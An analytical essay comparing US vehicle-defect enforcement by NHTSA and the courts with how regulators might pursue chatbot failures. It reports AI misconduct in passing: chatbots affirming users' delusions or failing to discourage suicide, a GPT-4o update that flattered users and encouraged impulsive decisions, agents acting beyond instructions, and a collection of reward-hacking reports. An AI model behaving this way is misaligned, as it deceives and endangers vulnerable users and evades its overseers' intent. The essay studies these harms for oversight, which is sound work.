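NHTSA received 35 public comments on its draft guidance. Some argued that guidance was no substitute for proper rules or performance standards. Others said that software and certain devices were not motor vehicle equipment. One wanted companies to monitor their systems constantly and report problems, because automated systems might fail without outward signs or interact badly with each other. NHTSA replied that the statute clearly covered the equipment and that standards take time to write, but it did not rule out adopting standards or a reporting duty later. It left cybersecurity for separate guidance.

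The commenter who wanted more reporting had identified a real problem. NHTSA had been learning about many crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver-assistance systems from the news, so in June 2021 it ordered companies to report such crashes. The objection about standards also proved important. In the bulletin, NHTSA told carmakers to plan for inattentive drivers but didn't say how attentive a system should keep them, so Tesla and NHTSA could disagree about whether Autopilot did enough.

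### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In August 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 765,000 Teslas after 11 crashes in which cars using Autopilot or its cruise control hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

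The failure was clearly defined, since investigators could easily agree on whether a Tesla had hit a vehicle at an emergency scene. In September, NHTSA demanded data on similar systems from 12 other carmakers. That month, Tesla sent its cars a software update to help them detect emergency lights at night. NHTSA then asked why Tesla had not filed a recall, since a company must report a safety defect whether it fixes the defect by updating software or replacing a part.

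NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022, after about ten months, and expanded it to some 830,000 cars. It had counted 16 crashes at emergency or road maintenance scenes and examined 191 other crashes to see whether the same problem extended beyond those scenes. It set aside 85 of the 191 because another driver had caused them or there was too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the Tesla's driver had not responded well enough to what was happening on the road. NHTSA therefore changed its main question from why the cars hit fire engines to whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive.

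The wider question required much more work. By the end, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489 of them, either because the evidence was too thin or because Autopilot was not in use or not to blame. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
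| The car left the road after the driver had switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 |

Foreseeable misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, which is a long time for a driver who is looking ahead.

Comparing Tesla with other carmakers helped NHTSA decide whether the drivers or the design was at fault. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined a weak check on drivers' attention with few limits on how they used its driving system. Comparing designs was probably more reliable than comparing crash totals would have been, because some carmakers detect far more of their crashes than others.

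Even Tesla's data had large gaps. The company mostly received automatic crash data when an air bag or similar device had deployed, and NHTSA estimated that air bags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The public also can't see everything Tesla reports. After a 2024 Model Y left a Missouri motorway and killed its driver, Tesla told NHTSA that its driver assistance had been on, but the public version of the filing contained redactions (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*).

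In December 2023, about 28 months after the case opened, Tesla recalled just over two million cars. It said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but wanted to resolve the investigation. Its software update made warnings more prominent, added checks on drivers who used automatic steering, and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA closed the engineering analysis in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query. The agency's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns, and it soon identified at least 20 crashes involving cars with the update. Owners also had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it. The query was still open in late 2025, long after its 120-day target.

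NHTSA can't tell from twenty crashes alone whether the update made a difference. It would also need to know how far people had driven on Autopilot before and after the update, and how many crashes the old software would have caused over the same distance. But letting drivers turn off part of a safety repair is a weakness however many crashes there are.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's case began with an even simpler failure. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was showing flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, then drove around it while children were getting off. US traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus showing these signals.

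NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It listed only the incident in its title, which came from a news report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been others. A regulator that relied only on a statistical screen would have had nothing to calculate.

School officials in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had fixed the problem and planned to file a recall. On 3 December the office sent a formal demand, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

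Waymo filed its recall on 10 December, less than eight weeks after the evaluation opened. Its report to the agency, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the failure to an August software release. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes treated a Waymo car stopped for a bus as an obstruction and drove the car past the bus. The company knew of no collisions connected with this behaviour, but it knew of 12 traffic citations for events between 25 September and 14 November.

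Waymo finished installing the repair on all 3,067 affected systems on 17 November, before it filed the report. The recall therefore brought no cars into a garage, but it added a public account of the cause and a legal duty to provide an adequate repair, which NHTSA could check.

Austin's schools were already sceptical because they had reported five more violations after Waymo's update, and Waymo declined a request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Violations continued in the new year. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active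 signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

For children at the bus stop, the January incident was the same failure as before, but it had a different cause. The recalled software fault concerned the car's attempts not to block the bus, while in January a person had given the car false information. The investigators noted that five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers were doing the same thing. NHTSA had defined the failure class by the traffic violation, so the January incident still counted. If the agency had defined it by the software fault, it might have closed the case.

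On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total is hidden in the public filing and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. A lack of citations does not show that there were no violations, because Waymo's first known incident did not result in a citation.

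A majority of the incidents could have come after the repair even if it made them less frequent. The faulty behaviour had been on the road for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished the repair, whereas NHTSA could count incidents for almost a year afterwards. If there were 20 violations in the first nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 school weeks, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8, or by more than 60%. If Waymo's cars were also meeting more buses each week, the rate per bus would have fallen even further.

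Even if the repair helped, it could be inadequate, because 30 violations are still too many for children's safety. NHTSA can determine whether it helped by finding out how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus in each period, which Waymo should be able to work out from its logs. If NHTSA meets its 120-day target, it will finish in early March 2027.

Waymo has also had different failures. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened a separate evaluation (NHTSA, 2026). In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

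### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, can handle city streets, turns and traffic lights, although in privately owned cars the driver still has to supervise it. One of its early recalls was as quick as Waymo's. Tesla had programmed the system to roll slowly through some stop signs. In early 2022, less than two weeks after NHTSA first met with the company about the feature, Tesla agreed to disable it in nearly 54,000 cars. There was little to investigate, because the behavior was intentional and the law required cars to stop.

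Later cases have been harder. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Investigators have to establish what the cameras could see, whether the system detected that its view had worsened, and whether the driver had enough warning, which are questions that traffic law doesn't answer.

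A second evaluation, opened in October 2025, is more like the Waymo case. It covers about 2.9 million Teslas and looks at traffic violations such as running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and had about 80 by early December. The violations are easy to recognise, but Tesla can point out that the driver was supposed to intervene, which Waymo can't do when nobody is in the car.

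Tesla will not have that defence for its driverless taxis. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition to investigate Tesla Robotaxis that allegedly exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency must decide by late January 2027 whether to grant the petition.

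NHTSA has also opened one inquiry into Tesla that didn't start from a failure. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the agency opened an audit query, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla had certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards, and whether it had treated some of them as inapplicable. NHTSA could act immediately, without waiting for a crash or complaint, because it could check the certification against existing standards.

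### What a chatbot case would lack

These cases suggest that starting with a specific failure makes an investigation easier mainly when the failure breaks a clear rule and the company controls the whole product. When the cause lies partly in how people use the product, investigators can still start with a specific failure, but the investigation may take years. The table compares these conditions for three failures.

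| What helps an investigation | Waymo passing school buses | Inattention on Autopilot | A chatbot affirming delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Yes, traffic law | No set level of attention | No set limit on affirmation |
| An outside record | Bus cameras and police citations | Police reports for some crashes | Rarely, unless a user shares the conversation |
| A duty to report | For crashes, but not for every violation | For many crashes | Not for ordinary cases |
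| A measure of use | Miles and encounters with buses | Miles on Autopilot, held by Tesla | Conversations, held by the developer |
| Control of the product | Waymo owns and updates every car | Tesla updates it, but drivers share control | The developer updates it, but users steer the conversation |

The chatbot case has more in common with Autopilot than with the school buses. A developer can say that the user caused the failure by insisting on a false belief, much as Tesla could blame a driver who looked away. NHTSA answered that carmakers must plan for foreseeable inattention. An AI agency could argue that developers must likewise plan for foreseeable delusions, but it would need a statute that supports the argument.

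The lack of an outside record may be an even bigger problem. Austin's school buses had cameras, so the district could count violations without asking Waymo. For delusional conversations, an agency would have to rely mainly on the developer's logs.

Investigators can test chatbots more easily than driving software. They can't safely send thousands of cars past children getting off a bus, but they can run thousands of scripted conversations in an afternoon and repeat them after an update. An AI agency could therefore use tests to gather some of the evidence that NHTSA has to wait for.

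Scripted tests can't show how often real users have such conversations, so the agency would still need the developer's usage figures from before and after the repair.

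## Proving the case in court

When a carmaker fights a recall order in court, a federal judge hears the evidence afresh. NHTSA has to show that the vehicle probably has a defect and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk. The statute defines a defect as "any defect" in performance, construction, components or materials, so judges in Washington had to work out what that meant in a series of appeals involving General Motors. AI cases will mostly fall under other laws, but an agency that brings them will also have to prove its case from many similar failures with no agreed explanation.

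### The wheels: failures without a known cause

In 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader told NHTSA's predecessor about an accident in which a wheel had failed on a GM pickup truck. GM had fitted 810,000 wheels of that type to about 200,000 trucks. It blamed owners for overloading their trucks and offered free replacements for the roughly 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies. The agency wanted GM to warn the other owners too, and sued when GM refused.

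The government collected affidavits from 160 owners who reported 436 failures. It argued that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever had caused them, and the trial judge agreed. GM replied that a failure should count only if the owner had kept within the truck's weight limits.

The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975). It held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, including the careless things owners predictably do. GM's own lawyer had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion".

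The court then divided the burden of proof. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government only has to show a significant number of failures and doesn't have to explain them. The court defined "significant" as more than a trivial number, judged by the failure rate, the record of similar parts and the part's importance to safety. The manufacturer can still win by proving that owners abused the part in ways the company could not have foreseen, such as loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds. The court reasoned that Congress wanted owners warned before they crashed, and that the government could hardly prove how every owner had loaded every truck.

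The government didn't win outright, because some of its own affidavits described heavily overloaded trucks, and the court sent the case back to let GM argue abuse at trial. An AI agency could have the same problem with its most alarming transcripts if they show a user working for hours to get a particular answer. Under the court's reasoning, a delusional user who presses a chatbot to agree would probably count as foreseeable, especially since OpenAI has published an estimate of how many such users it has. A user who disables the safeguards with a specially written prompt looks more like the owner with the 12,000-pound truck.

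### The steering arms: when a risk is unreasonable

The next case concerned the pitman arm in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. This part links the steering shaft to the rods that turn the front wheels, and if it breaks, the driver can't steer. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for those of adjacent years. By the time of the appeal, GM no longer denied the defect, but it argued that the arms broke only under high stress at low speed, mainly in parking. Its expert predicted that broken arms in the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would cause one incapacitating injury and one lesser injury, with less than a 1% chance of a death. The trial judge found for GM.

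The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), a very short opinion. The judges relied on three undisputed facts: the replacement sales, the failures while people were driving, and the loss of control that followed. The majority found these enough to show an unreasonable risk without a trial and didn't discuss GM's forecast.

Judge Harold Leventhal, who had written the wheels opinion, dissented in part. He agreed that a systematic defect in a vital part is presumably an unreasonable risk, but would have given GM a new trial to show that the arms failed only where failure was harmless. But he thought GM's forecast rested on poor data. GM had known for years about an unusual number of failures and could have asked its dealers and customers what happened, but it relied on the small number of complaints. The same criticism would apply to an AI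 developer that never searches its logs for conversations in which its model affirmed a delusion, then cites the small number of complaints as evidence of safety.

### The brakes: when complaints aren't failures

NHTSA lost the third case even though it had far more complaints. It alleged that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars locked too early when drivers braked, which made the cars spin. By February 1985 the agency said it had more than 4,000 complaints of probable early lock-up. The judge ruled for GM after 113 days of trial.

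The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), mainly because wheels don't break in ordinary use unless something is wrong with them, whereas any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a slippery road. More than 80% of the reported skids had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. The drivers were honest and experienced, but they couldn't know whether a sound car would have skidded in the same conditions. NHTSA therefore had to show that these skids would not have occurred without a defect.

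The test results helped GM. The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars and found that the X-cars were no more likely to lock their rear wheels. NHTSA's own results agreed with GM's. Nobody could find a mechanical cause or reproduce the incidents drivers had described.

NHTSA also argued that drivers complained about X-cars unusually often, but its own publicity had made those complaints unreliable as evidence. In January 1983 it gave television networks film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. NHTSA didn't tell the networks that the surface was slippery or that the test driver had been instructed not to steer or ease off the brakes. More reports arrived in the following two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. In the sample of complaints that NHTSA analysed, 91% mentioned the bad publicity.

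The court kept its ruling narrow. It said that complaints alone might prove a defect in another case, and that the government still didn't have to supply an engineering explanation, though a judge could consider the lack of one.

When a chatbot affirms a user's delusion, its reply is like the wheel. The transcript records exactly what the chatbot wrote, so an agency doesn't have to rely on the user's impression of it, and investigators can send the same messages again to see if the failure recurs. The user's breakdown is more like the skid, because people also become psychotic without using a chatbot. An agency would therefore do better to define the failure as the reply and treat the breakdown as evidence of the risk.

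The agency should also compare products before it sues. Suppose one chatbot affirms a delusion in 80 of 1,000 scripted conversations and a rival does so in 30. The difference is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about three to seven, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two chatbots scored the same, the company's lawyers could use that in its defense. The agency could still argue that both were unsafe, but it would need a fixed standard to judge them by.

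### Seven ruptures in 51 million inflators

It is less clear how few failures can count as significant. ARC Automotive's air bag inflators have raised that question for more than a decade. According to NHTSA's *Supplemental Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver and Passenger Air Bag Inflators* (2024), ARC and a licensee made about 51 million of them for vehicles that 13 carmakers sold in the United States. Seven had ruptured there, injuring at least seven people and killing one. At least four more had ruptured abroad, including one that killed a driver in Canada.

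NHTSA traces the problem to friction welding, in which a machine spins one metal part against another until the heat joins them. The process can leave loose metal inside the inflator. When the air bag deploys, this debris can block the gas's only way out, so pressure builds until the inflator bursts and throws metal at the people in the car. Weak welds can also make it burst.

Seven ruptures among 51 million inflators is about one for every 7.3 million. In the wheels case, the failures in the affidavits alone came to about one for every 1,900 wheels. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a wheel is in use whenever the truck moves, while most inflators never deploy. Still, no court in the GM cases had to decide whether as few as seven failures were enough.

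NHTSA argues that the ruptures are enough to prove a defect because a sound inflator doesn't rupture at all. The ruptured inflators came from different plants and years, but ARC and its licensee had used the same welding process for all 51 million. At least 23 others had burst for similar reasons in ARC's factory tests. In 2017 ARC began using automated cameras to look for debris, and by March 2023 it had rejected 195,166 inflators. It had not checked the inflators it sold earlier this way.

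On severity, NHTSA relies on another D.C. Circuit ruling against GM from 1977, about carburettors that could cause engine fires. NHTSA reads it to mean that even a negligible number of expected incidents can be unreasonable if the danger is grave enough. The agency also quotes the steering-arm case, but two of the quoted passages come from Leventhal's partial dissent. The majority said it agreed with much of that opinion, so the passages carry some weight, but they aren't the court's holding.

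ARC has called the seven ruptures random, one-off manufacturing anomalies and says carmakers handled them with small recalls of the affected batches. It also said NHTSA had a hypothesis rather than technical conclusions, according to Fortune's *The feds wants to force a Tennessee company to recall 52 million* (2023). Several carmakers objected that nobody had confirmed a root cause. Others wanted NHTSA to leave out passenger-side inflators or particular models. NHTSA answered that ruptures had continued outside the recalled batches and that the law doesn't require a root cause.

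Some of the companies' evidence is weaker than it looks. During the investigation, manufacturers took 918 inflators from salvage yards and set them off, and none ruptured. But if one inflator in 100,000 would rupture, a test of that size would produce no ruptures about 99% of the time. NHTSA added that most of these inflators dated from 2001 to 2004, so they didn't represent the whole group.

NHTSA's comparison with other manufacturers is also open to attack. Leaving aside Takata's inflators, it had 18 reports of confirmed ruptures in other companies' products and excluded all but one. Ten had happened abroad, six seemed to involve substandard or imitation parts, and in the last, the inflator had tool marks and the carmaker denied it had ruptured. That left seven ruptures for ARC and one for everyone else. If a judge put the six substandard or imitation parts back in, the count would be seven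 each. A company's lawyers would certainly raise this, though NHTSA was probably right to exclude those parts, since counterfeits are weak evidence of how well legitimate companies make inflators.

No judge has considered any of this. Fortune's *US hits pause massive recall nearly 50 million automobile air bag inflators* (2024) reported that in December 2024 NHTSA backed away from seeking the recall and said it would investigate further. Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA puts off recall of Delphi ARC Automotive airbags* reported that the agency wanted more information about differences between the inflators, vehicles and production lines. The carmakers had asked for something similar, but four months earlier the agency had said that more analysis was unlikely to help. The matter was still pending in spring 2026.

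NHTSA did order a different inflator recall on 29 April 2026, its first recall order in decades. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026) explains that the inflators came from a Chinese company, DTN, and that people had apparently imported them illegally as replacement parts. NHTSA knew of 12 ruptures and issued its final decision 27 days after its initial one. Sidley suggests that the agency moved quickly partly because DTN was unlikely to mount much of a legal challenge. DTN denies that its inflators were in American vehicles, and NHTSA has no list of the affected cars, so the agency doesn't expect a normal recall.

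An AI agent that very rarely enters a hospital's systems without instructions would raise the same problem as ARC's inflators. A tester would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure. The agency would probably have to argue from a few known incidents and a shared cause, as NHTSA does.

### Unfairness, deception and the wording of an order

American agencies will bring most chatbot cases under consumer protection law, which doesn't require proof of a defect. The FTC can prove deception by showing that a company's claims or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. To prove unfairness, it has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A documented pattern of failures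 can help show that a safety claim was false or that injury was likely, but not whether users could have avoided the injury or whether the benefits to other users outweighed it.

The agency must also ask for an order that a court can enforce, which the FTC failed to do in *LabMD v. FTC*. A manager at LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, which exposed the personal details of about 9,300 people. The FTC alleged many security failings and in 2016 ordered the company to set up a comprehensive and reasonably designed security program.

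In 2018 the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the order. The judges assumed that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, but the order didn't tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. They imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD lacked some safeguard. Experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed it, and the judge could not fairly punish the company for breaking such an unclear command.

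The judges also wrote that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs. That strongly supports starting with a specific failure, but it concerns only the order. The court didn't bar the FTC from investigating a company's security as a whole, and the FTC has since written more detailed orders. Other federal appeals courts don't have to follow the ruling.

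A narrow case can also end in a vague order. An order to take reasonable steps against affirming delusions would have much the same weakness as the one in *LabMD*. A clearer order might require the developer to run an agreed set of 1,000 conversations before each release and hold back any version that affirms a delusion in more than 20 of them.

The FTC's case against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing tool, had a different weakness. One of the tool's features wrote customer reviews from very little input, adding specific details the user had not supplied. The FTC said some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and in 2024 it accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive others. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC finalized an order barring it from selling review-writing services.

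Two of the five commissioners had dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency. They objected that the tool had legitimate uses and that the FTC had not identified a single false review that anyone had posted. In December 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC set the order aside. It said the complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

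The FTC withdrew its Rytr order even though the order was specific and concerned a single feature, so a narrow target isn't enough if the agency has evidence only of what users could do. But no court ruled on the FTC's legal theory. Control of the commission had changed, and the White House had asked the FTC to review earlier orders that might hold back AI, so politics may explain the withdrawal just as well as the law does. The FTC might have kept the order if it had matched a few hundred reviews written with Rytr to fake reviews posted on a shopping site.

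### The states against OpenAI

The state suits against OpenAI are the largest current test of these laws on a chatbot, and they start from harm that the states say has already happened. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the October complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states tie these failure classes together with one accusation, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

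That accusation fits the ordinary state laws against deceptive business practices, such as the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. California's Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful and unfair practices, which could help with a complaint about how a company develops and tests its models. If the case is based on a company's promises, investigators can compare what it told parents with what its staff knew, and don't need to explain why the model behaves as it does. NHTSA took a similar approach when it fined Toyota for reporting its defective pedals late.

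A subpoena requires much less proof than a lawsuit. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 ruling in *United States v. Morton Salt*, a federal agency can generally demand records if the inquiry is within its powers, the demand isn't too vague and the records are reasonably relevant. Many state courts apply similar tests. That helps explain how 42 attorneys general could send OpenAI such a broad subpoena. So except in cases of retaliation, a broad inquiry is not much harder to defend at this stage than a narrow one.

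OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Its filings in private suits better show how it may argue in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued the company that August. OpenAI answered that Raine had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, had been at risk before using it, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

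This argument resembles the one about overloaded trucks. The wheels ruling doesn't apply to chatbots, but its reasoning would make it hard for OpenAI to call a distressed teenager an unforeseeable user. OpenAI's point about Raine's earlier condition is stronger, because it concerns whether ChatGPT caused the death. The states can partly avoid that question by seeking an injunction or civil penalties for deception, since they can usually rely on statements that were likely to mislead, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Causation matters much more if they seek compensation for injured users or claim that the product itself was unfair.

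OpenAI may also argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. In 1991, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable after two people relied on its mushroom encyclopaedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court wouldn't treat the ideas in a book as a defective product. The states could reply that a chatbot generates its advice for one person, who may have told it that they are ill. The states have a stronger case against OpenAI's advertising, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims.

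The third possible defence is Section 230, the 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a forum that hosts a user's dangerous advice. It seems unlikely to cover advice that ChatGPT writes, although OpenAI could argue that the words came partly from the user or from a website the model was summarising. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers such advice. A claim based on OpenAI's own promises largely avoids this issue.

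No court has yet ruled on these defences in the state suits. The closest guide is a private case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had used its chatbot heavily before taking his own life. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the mother's claims proceed and said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

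### How much a narrow case helps

A narrow case is easier to defend on some points than on others, as the table shows.

| What the agency must do | Narrow case on affirmed delusions | Broad case on a developer's safety management |
|---|---|---|
| Get the records | Easy | Usually almost as easy |
| Show that something went wrong | Easier, with transcripts and repeated tests | Harder, unless the company broke a specific duty |
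| Show that the product was responsible | Hard without a comparison or fixed standard | Hard |
| Show that it caused injury | Hard | Hard, and harder still if nobody has been hurt |
| Answer a free speech defence | Hard if the order controls what the chatbot says | Often easier if the order concerns testing and records |
| Write an enforceable order | Easier | Harder, but possible with detailed duties |

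Free speech concerns weaken the usual case for starting narrowly. An order that stops a chatbot from agreeing with certain beliefs is about as specific as an order can be, but it also comes closest to the government deciding what a model may output. The agency could reduce that risk by ordering the company to run tests and publish the results, or to stop advertising a level of safety it hasn't reached.

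Broad cases are also easier to prove when the law creates a clear duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a court can easily check whether a company has done so. Deciding whether the framework is good enough is much harder. In Europe, courts may first have to decide whether the AI Act's research exemption covers a model still in testing. An American agency without such a statute has to rely on general consumer law. A count of the times a model affirmed users' delusions, along with a false safety claim, would give the agency more to show a judge than a general argument that the model is dangerous.

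## Whether fixing one failure prevents the next

Critics often compare narrow cases to whack-a-mole, the game where another mole pops up after each hit. The comparison covers several problems. A repair may treat a symptom but not its cause. It may stop the failures people complained about but miss close variants, as Toyota's first floor mat recall did. The company's next version may undo the repair. Or the repair may only move the harm elsewhere. NHTSA had some of these problems in mind when it opened inquiries into Tesla's and Waymo's recall repairs.

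The critics claim that even a long series of enforcement cases would leave total harm about where it started. This is a stronger claim than saying that each fix is imperfect, because an imperfect fix can still be worth having.

### A simple model of the objection

Whether they are right depends on three quantities:

reduction in total harm = share of harm covered × effectiveness of repair × (1 − displacement)

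The share covered is the proportion of all harm that comes from the failure classes the agency tackles. Effectiveness is the proportion of that harm the repairs remove, and displacement is the proportion of the removed harm that comes back elsewhere.

Suppose there are 100 failure classes and the harm from each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second then does half as much harm as the first, and the tenth does a tenth as much. The top five account for

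(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) = 2.28/5.19

or 44% of all harm. If repairs are 80% effective and a quarter of the removed harm comes back, the agency reduces total harm by about 26%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Calculation | Reduction in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 26% |
| Repairs miss many close variants and are only 40% effective | 0.44 × 0.4 × 0.75 | 13% |
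| 60% of the removed harm comes back | 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 14% |
| Nothing comes back, and the repairs also prevent some related failures, adding a quarter to the benefit | 0.44 × 0.8 × 1.25 | 44% |
| The agency picks the classes ranked 21 to 25 | 0.042 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 2.5% |

Picking the wrong classes reduces the benefit of enforcement far more than poor repairs do. The benefit of each additional case also falls quickly. The next five cases would reduce harm by only another seven percentage points, and the agency would need 42 cases to halve it.

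The example depends on harm being concentrated in a few classes. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* allows a rough check. It collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, mostly from software developers' forums and similar sites. The five most common of its 13 categories account for 88% of the labels, compared with 72% under the 1/rank rule. But nobody has verified the reports, 41% describe no real damage, and the second-largest category is a catch-all, "other misalignment". Each category probably contains many failure classes, so harm may be much less concentrated than the labels suggest.

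The model also assumes that no new failures appear. Suppose instead that the agency closes five cases a year, always on the most harmful remaining classes of failure, while new products bring new classes that each add 1% of the original harm. The table starts from a total harm of 100.

| End of year | Total harm with 2 new classes a year | With 10 new classes a year | With 10 new classes a year and no cases |
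|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 84 | 110 |
| 2 | 70 | 86 | 120 |
| 3 | 68 | 92 | 130 |
| 4 | 66 | 98 | 140 |
| 5 | 65 | 105 | 150 |

With ten new classes a year, the critics are right that the agency falls behind. By the fifth year, harm is higher than when the agency started, although it would have been much higher without the 25 cases. Once the agency has dealt with the largest classes, five cases a year offset only three new classes. It would then need a way to prevent whole groups of failures, such as rules for a category of products.

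### Recalls and policing

Car recalls seem to reduce accidents. Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?*, compared US accident records with recalls of particular models. A 10% increase in a model's recall rate was associated with 0.78% to 1.6% fewer accidents. The reduction was greater when the defect was hazardous, and recalled models with higher repair rates had fewer accidents afterwards.

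Drivers cause most accidents, so one would expect fixing defects to have only a small effect on the total. It is harder to tell how much of the effect came from the repairs, because a recall notice may also make people drive more carefully. Owners leave about a quarter to a third of recalled vehicles unrepaired. AI developers don't have that problem, since they can update a model for every user at once.

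Criminologists have studied displacement more directly, because police often concentrate on a few high-crime streets and residents worry that offenders will move elsewhere. In Jersey City, Weisburd and colleagues (2006) studied two areas with street drug dealing and prostitution, along with the surrounding streets, during a police crackdown. Crime didn't move to those streets, which improved too. A 2019 review of 65 studies of this kind of policing, by Braga and colleagues, found that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

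A much larger experiment in Bogotá gave a less encouraging result. Blattman and colleagues (2021) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to nearby streets, and the researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2% to 3%. But they found tentative evidence that murders and rapes fell by about 5%.

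One plausible explanation is that a thief who avoids a patrolled street still wants money, while a fight that police prevent may never happen at all. Something similar may apply to AI. Waymo's software fault was a specific mistake in one release, and nothing was pushing the cars to pass school buses in some other way. But if a developer trains a chatbot to win users' approval, that pressure remains even after the developer stops the chatbot from affirming delusions. An agency should expect more displacement when a company fixes a failure but leaves the incentive behind it in place.

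### Whether a repair survives the next version

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, without an order from any agency. The update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

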